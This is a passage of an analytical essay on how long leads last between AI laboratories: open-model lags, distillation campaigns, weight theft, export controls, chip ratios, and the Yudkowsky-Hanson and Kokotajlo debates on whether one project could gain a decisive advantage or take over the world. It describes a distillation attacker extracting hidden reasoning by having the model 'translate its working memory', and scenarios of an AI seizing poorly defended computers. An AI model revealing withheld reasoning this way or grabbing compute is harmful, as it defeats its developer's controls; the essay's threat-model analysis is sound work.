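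The leading closed laboratories are closer together. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026, and it tied with the six-week-old Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) lists the two together at the top of the index.

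Different laboratories also lead in different subjects. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. For a laboratory that wants its models to do AI research, a lead in programming may matter more than the overall score.

All these lags are shorter than the one to three years typical of major processes in the Yale survey. But open models still haven't caught up with closed ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, says they are in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks.

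### What the scores leave out

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions or similar ones, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give this as one reason benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, the open models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

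The choice of tests can also greatly change the estimated lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the British institute put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had even more uneven results in July 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5 on a private set of office tasks. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published two days later, K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). A figure like "three months behind" is therefore an average over abilities that spread at very different speeds.

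Other errors can make rivals look further behind than they are. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Rivals may also have better models than their open ones. Alibaba, for instance, offered its large Qwen3-Max model only through its own service.

The largest unknown is what the laboratories haven't released. Raschka warns that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, so for seven months nobody outside the company could have measured its lead.

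### When rivals get the finished model

A rival can obtain a finished model or learn how to make the next one. Similarly, someone can run the GCC compiler if they have its machine code, but with the source code they can also change it and build a better version.

Open weights are closer to machine code than to source code, because the recipient can run the model and train it further but can't repeat the original training. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

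A finished model is still valuable months later. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Developers of closed models can monitor and block such use, but nobody can recall published weights.

A rival can pay to use a model without having its weights. The rival's programmers can then get much of the research help that the leading lab's own programmers get, unless the leading lab stops them. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of its terms, which bar customers from building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard in the industry.

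A rival can also become a customer of a strong model, send it a very large number of questions, and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Step-by-step reasoning makes especially good training data because it shows how the model reached an answer. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) reports that one attacker got around this by asking the model to act as a translator and put its "previous working memory" into Japanese.

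In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why the accounts were hard to tell from ordinary heavy users. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

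Distillation's contribution to the Chinese companies' progress is disputed. A joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), calls it "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributed. Both also have reasons to emphasise it, since Anthropic competes with these companies and the agencies work for a government competing with China.

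Distillation is like cutting a screw from someone else's lead screw. The copy can be nearly as good as the original, but its maker doesn't learn how to correct the original's errors. Distillation can give a laboratory a better starting point in its search for improvements, but to get ahead of the leader, the laboratory has to find some that the leader's model can't demonstrate.

A rival could steal either a model or the method for making it. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them. Those files would mainly have helped someone build the computers for training new models. A model's weights are easier to carry off. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. After Meta gave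 the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, someone posted them publicly within about a week.

### When rivals learn to make the next one

Some methods spread through papers, as the Transformer and DeepSeek's recipe for training reasoning models did. Papers usually leave out the small practical choices, such as which data to discard or what to do when a training run goes wrong. People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

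Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, much as Maudslay's pupils set up their own workshops, and it soon became one of OpenAI's main competitors. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million, so it evidently valued what they knew.

The best statistics on staff moves cover ordinary companies. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) used 460 million job records to track AI workers as they moved between more than 16,000 American firms from 2010 to 2023. Firms benefited from the AI investments of the companies they hired from, and the effect was two to three times as large as for other information technology. Hiring brought little benefit unless the workers came from firms with few layers of management and a habit of rapid experimentation. Leading AI laboratories probably fit that description, but the study doesn't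 measure them separately.

Suppliers can sell the means of making the next model to several rivals at once. Nvidia sells better chips to competing laboratories, and data firms sell them training examples written by experts. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of one such firm, Scale AI. Google and OpenAI, which had been customers, then cut back their work with it. *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) discusses whether American data companies should sell to China. Even if a laboratory guards its weights carefully, a rival may be able to buy similar training material from the same supplier.

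Automated research makes the distinction between the model and the method less clear. A rival that copied a model capable of AI research could use it to develop better models, whereas a stolen power loom couldn't design a better loom. The rival would still lack the leader's training data and records of past experiments, though the model could help to replace them. If AI agents make most of the discoveries, fewer employees will understand those discoveries well enough to take them to another company. Rivals would then gain more from stealing model weights and less from hiring the leader's employees.

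### Holding back models and methods

A rival can't distil or rent a model that its developer keeps to itself. Suppose two laboratories are equally good at research, but one releases each model immediately while the other waits three months. The second will seem to be three months behind, though it isn't. It can also use each model in its own research for three months before any customer can.

Maudslay did something similar when he used his lathes to make engines and apparently sold no lathes. An AI laboratory that keeps its newest model to itself gives up less revenue, because it can sell its previous model in the meantime. But it needs revenue to buy chips, and chips serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. Boston Manufacturing had much the same problem when it divided its looms between its own mills and its customers. Customers may also leave if competitors release better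 models, which limits how long a laboratory can delay a release.

Laboratories also keep their methods secret. For example, Anthropic recently redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid speeding up other developers. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, secrecy was likewise the leading way to protect processes.

Keeping a method secret doesn't hide the fact that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. It hid the raw reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later, with its weights and a paper explaining its approach. The American agencies say that DeepSeek targeted reasoning abilities in its distillation campaigns, so copying may account for part of that speed. Either way, OpenAI's lead lasted about four months, and DeepSeek's paper then gave every other laboratory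 a published method to start from.

### Export controls on AI

Governments have started to treat AI models as Britain once treated textile machines. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but a new administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

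These exceptions leave most of the channels open. Foreign companies could still distil a Chinese model through its public service or download weights that are already published. The draft could matter more for future open models, since the government can refuse even a licence that is normally easy to get. Refusals would mostly affect people outside the leading laboratories, who rely on Chinese companies for the best open models.

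People evaded Britain's old bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, even though smuggling a machine or recruiting a mechanic took far more effort than copying a model's weights. Controls on chip-design software worked better because customers need regular updates from the vendor. The developer of a closed model can likewise cut customers off, but it can't stop someone who has the weights from using them.

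### Knowing the method without the chips

Chips are much harder to copy than weights. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. New capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If China's yearly additions were a seventh of America's and grew at that rate, they would take a little over two years to reach America's present level, since 2.5^2.1 ≈ 7. That puts China about two years behind in chips, while its best open model is about three months behind.

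The two lags can differ so much because a follower needs less computing power than a leader. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but the two models scored within two points of each other. Moonshot could use methods published in the meantime and skip approaches that had already failed elsewhere, while a company trying to make the best model also has to spend computing power on approaches that fail.

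Computing power also limits what a company can do with a model it already has. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions to Kimi K3 three days after the launch because it had run short of capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Because Moonshot had published the weights, companies with more chips could run K3 for their own customers. In Teece's terms, Moonshot had the invention, but the complementary asset, computing power, belonged to other firms. EMI was in the same position with its CT scanner, although it did not choose to give the design away.

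The chip shortage would slow a rival more if AI did the research. Suppose a rival steals the leader's best model and all its methods but has a seventh of its chips. It can run a seventh as many AI researchers and has a seventh as much computing for their experiments. In the formula that combines research labour with computing, dividing both inputs by seven divides the output by seven, whatever the value of ρ, so the rival would fall behind even though it started level with the leader.

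Cemented carbide similarly reached the United States about a decade before American lathes were strong enough to make good use of it. But American toolmakers could learn to build stronger lathes themselves. China's chipmakers have a harder task because they can't buy ASML's best equipment.

The seven-to-one ratio may exaggerate China's disadvantage, since Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. It also compares countries, so it doesn't measure how far one American laboratory could get ahead of another. Google designs its own AI chips, and in a single quarter of 2026 its partner Broadcom doubled the total computing power of those it shipped. If Google learned Anthropic's methods, it would probably have enough chips to use them.

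## How large a lead in AI would be decisive?

A laboratory that is three months ahead of its rivals can take customers from them. It would need a much larger lead to defy its own government, and a still larger one to defy every government. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the highest standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Bostrom thought that whether a project gained such a lead would depend mostly on the speed of the take-off, meaning how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the take-off lasts days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, whereas many projects will go through it side by side if it lasts decades.

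In an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers debated whether the atomic bomb could have given the United States a decisive lead. One thought the country could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities while nobody else had the bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. KatjaGrace added that even if the country could have done it, a small group of Americans would have struggled to do it alone.

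In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He pointed out that even then it would produce only $10 trillion a year, a modest share of the world's output, which was nearly $80 trillion. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

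Even a country that dominated the world economy might be unable to overrule other states. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), treats economic growth as a route to a decisive advantage. In an exchange posted under the essay on LessWrong, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still can't dictate to either, he argued, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson answered that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons eventually, but admitted that this was speculative. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* also assumes that a sufficiently strong AI could upend deterrence. If so, the technology that overcomes deterrence would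 make the lead decisive, and a large economy would mainly be a way to get that technology.

### Smooth, steep or full of cliffs

In Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky describes three possible landscapes for a technology. In a smooth one, nobody comes to dominate even if everyone keeps their discoveries secret. In a steep one, the leader compounds its advantage and pulls away if participants hoard their discoveries, but if they share them, even the leader controls only a small part of the progress. In a landscape with cliffs, everyone may share everything up to some date, and then one participant makes one more discovery that gives it the option of taking over the world.

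If people expect a winner-take-all race and stop sharing their work, they can create such a race, but only if the landscape is steep. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. The four historical technologies look smooth, but we can't be sure because so few of their secrets were kept. For example, Maudslay might have moved far ahead of his competitors if his workmen had never left.

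He gave several reasons for expecting cliffs in AI, and they don't all have to be true:

- When an AI's improvements feed back into its own design, the process should either peter out or run away. A steady climb would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.
- Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, so a few last changes to a mind may make an enormous difference. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion.
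- An AI might suddenly get far more computing power by renting it or by taking over badly defended computers. Even if 10,000 times the computing made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, every later improvement would run on all the new hardware.
- At some point an AI would understand the theory of AI as well as its designers did, and could then redesign itself completely.
- AIs with different designs would find it hard to use one another's improvements, so each improvement would tend to stay where it was made.

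The last reason no longer holds up well, because most leading models now share the Transformer design and a laboratory can train its model on the answers of a competitor's. The argument about computing power is also weaker now. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that suddenly took over much of the internet, but a laboratory that already had a tenth of the world's AI chips could gain at most tenfold by getting the rest. The first reason is still unsettled. Anthropic's loop, with a *k* of very roughly 0.38, has neither petered out nor run away, but people still do part of the work, and Yudkowsky was writing about a fully automated loop.

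Hanson replied that people can see any technology as winner-take-all if they expect others to see it that way. He said that someone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than any earlier invention therefore needs "a damn good additional argument". He understood Yudkowsky to be predicting that one AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, and estimated that this would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky thought that estimate was too high. He expected some years of progress up to a critical point, then growth by a factor of between a hundred and a million before the AI had nanotechnology. He also said that his argument would hold just as well if the take-off lasted two years.

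Hanson still wasn't persuaded. He argued that in a real economy, dozens of things speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. Runaway growth needs a feedback loop much stronger than everything that slows it down. He also wanted new theories tested on familiar cases before anyone applied them to the distant future.

Yudkowsky's best answer was that familiar cases often fit several theories equally well. Moore's law might describe how much chips improve per year, or how much they improve per year of work by human researchers whose brains never get faster. The historical data fit both readings, but the two imply different outcomes once the researchers run on the chips. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of help from AI. This early evidence favours the second reading, though a doubling over a year is far from an abrupt jump.

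### A short lead in a fast race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to show that a lead in AI could be decisive even without sudden jumps in progress. Suppose AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At the faster pace, a lead of about four months to three years should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead would have given then.

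Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. AI companies can also survive for years on investors' money, so they don't have to sell everything they invent. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over if it chose to.

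The historical step has problems. An army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would soon have run short of fuel and spare parts that the world of 1910 couldn't supply. The arithmetic also seems slightly wrong. Kokotajlo's closing scenario treats a six-month lead as worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is only 5 to 50 years.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew the argument. The argument had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. The same is true of AI projects if each makes all its own discoveries. If the leader makes only 10% of the discoveries it uses, the other 90% act like a wind that pushes both cars equally.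 The leader still gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

The formula *m*^*L* (yearly improvement raised to the power of the lag in years) shows how much depends on this. In the table, progress starts at threefold a year and then speeds up. The lag either stays fixed, shrinks in proportion to the pace, or is half fixed and half shrinking.

| Yearly improvement | 3-month lead: fixed | 3-month lead: half shrinks | 3-month lead: all shrinks | 12-month lead: fixed | 12-month lead: half shrinks | 12-month lead: all shrinks |
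|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 10 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 100 times | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| 1,000 times | 5.6 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1,000 | 55 | 3 |

A twelve-month lead becomes enormous only if the lag stays fixed as progress speeds up. Otherwise, faster progress gives the leader no extra advantage. A three-month lead stays modest in every column of the table.

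It is hard to say which of these numbers would be decisive, because nobody has a good way to convert a multiple of AI capability into a multiple of power. World output doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era, so Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead meant a factor of about four in output. At Forethought's early-2025 estimate of four doublings a year in effective training compute, a laboratory one year ahead would have had a sixteenfold lead in that compute, but it couldn't have conquered anyone.

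The lag itself is easier to check. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, open models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, and one tested in 2026 was four to seven months behind. The newer lag falls between no change and the three to five months expected if the lag had halved as Anthropic's pace doubled. This is a weak test, because it compares one laboratory's general progress with other companies' scores in a single field, but it supports neither extreme.

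A mixture makes sense because AI can help a rival study a stolen model but can't do much to speed up construction or the courts. Kokotajlo still thought a take-off lasting several years could give one company a decisive lead if about 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside it. The top of the rough estimate for a leading laboratory's in-house share, 13% to 32%, just reaches that level, but the estimate covers only progress in AI, and a company would also need progress in many other areas.

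Software also has a ceiling. Forethought guesses that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that effective compute might double once a day at the fastest. Twelve orders of magnitude is about 40 doublings, so at that speed the leader would reach the limits in about six weeks. A rival three months behind would catch up three months later. In the meantime, the leader would have to use its better software to build something that lasts, such as factories.

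### Outgrowing everyone else

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, because an economy could then turn its output into more workers. In its illustration, the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

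where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* here is a growth constant, not the loop gain. Take two trading blocs, with 60% and 40% of world output. The formula sends the larger one to infinity at a certain date, which no real economy could reach. Halfway to that date, the larger bloc has 67% of world output. It has 86% after nine-tenths of the time and 98% after 99% of it.

The larger bloc wins here only because it starts larger. Countries that trade grow together, so a country with less than half of world output can't win this way if everyone else trades with one another. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73%.) But Britain started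 from a very small share, took generations to rise, and never reached half of world output.

Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A country that expects its economy to double at least once a year might accept that loss, or it might avoid any fall in output by separating gradually.

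Forethought finds the spread of technology a much harder obstacle. The leading country has to invent things that others can copy, and its own companies want to sell them. For example, American AI firms would compete to advise a German manufacturer on using its existing factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most of the new machines might be too. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that a group of allies extends today's controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. That would resemble the nineteenth century, when a group of industrial countries outgrew everyone else.

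A group that did this would also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to begin, though a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the winners together. The winner could also try to make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where more than 99.9% of the sun's energy goes unused.

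A single company would have a harder time gaining a decisive lead. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, and has nine months before anyone catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion and passes the rest of the world. But Davidson had estimated that the doubling time would be about a year soon after human-level AI arrives, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

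Davidson later decided that this was too pessimistic, because the company would start building after a burst of software progress and so would have much better AI. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he says the most plausible version has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that starts at about a month and then shortens. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would end with $16 trillion, or 4% of the rest of the world's total. To match the rest of the world, it would have to double its capital about every 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against the company, though less confidently than before.

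Much of the disagreement in that discussion was about ASML. One participant thought that a company with superintelligent AI could deal directly with ASML's suppliers, or hire away its staff, and have its own machines in less than six months. Davidson expected many months of delay, because ASML had built up its factories from years of its suppliers' output and would be hard to hack. A company with a six-month lead could lose it by underestimating this delay.

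Slow adoption by customers can also hold a leader back. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt a new technology only as fast as people can change their habits, rules and workplaces, which took decades when factories adopted electricity. If they are right, a company with very capable AI might wait years for the revenue it needs to buy robots. Slow adoption would do less to hold back research inside the laboratory, or hacking, which doesn't need the victim's cooperation.

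### Governments

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to stop the leader. Christiano thought a firm on its way to economic dominance would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. Carl Shulman, who took part in the 2008 debate, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a firm in private hands. When Yudkowsky said a take-off could last two years, Hanson answered that if the AI was visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

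The US government has since shown that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic didn't restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published that October, describes the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic had to comply even though it was a market leader. But withdrawing a model mainly stops customers from using it, and a government worried about a runaway loop would also have to stop the laboratory from using the model in its own research.

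Governments can also widen a lead. If a state takes over the leading laboratory, a company's lead becomes a national one. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant suggested that a leading company might persuade the US government to merge rivals' chips into one project to beat China, with the company's own models and managers in charge. Kokotajlo argues in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company with very capable AI might not have to fight the government if it could gain control through lobbying and activism. The company would then need to be far ahead of other lobbyists, which is much easier than being ahead of the armed forces.

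### Spending the lead

A leader in AI can use its lead to slow down and work on safety instead of getting further ahead. The length of the lead limits how long it can do this before a less careful competitor overtakes it.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

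A six-week pause would use up half of a laboratory's three-month lead. If progress is threefold a year, its advantage would fall from 1.32 times to 1.15 times. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival, OpenAI, was probably much shorter, at least in public models, since OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 in about a week. Unless Anthropic has far better private models, the pause puts it at risk of falling behind.

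The delay may also give the world as a whole very little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of six weeks. A small effect makes sense if other laboratories carry on and Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas. But the estimate doesn't count what Anthropic does with the time, and six weeks of security work could matter a good deal if it prevents a theft.

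Rivals could gain more time by slowing down together. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and many co-authors for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China become extremely open with each other about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. In Yudkowsky's steep landscape, this openness would also keep either country from pulling away. If there is a cliff, both would have to stop before reaching it, without knowing exactly where it is.
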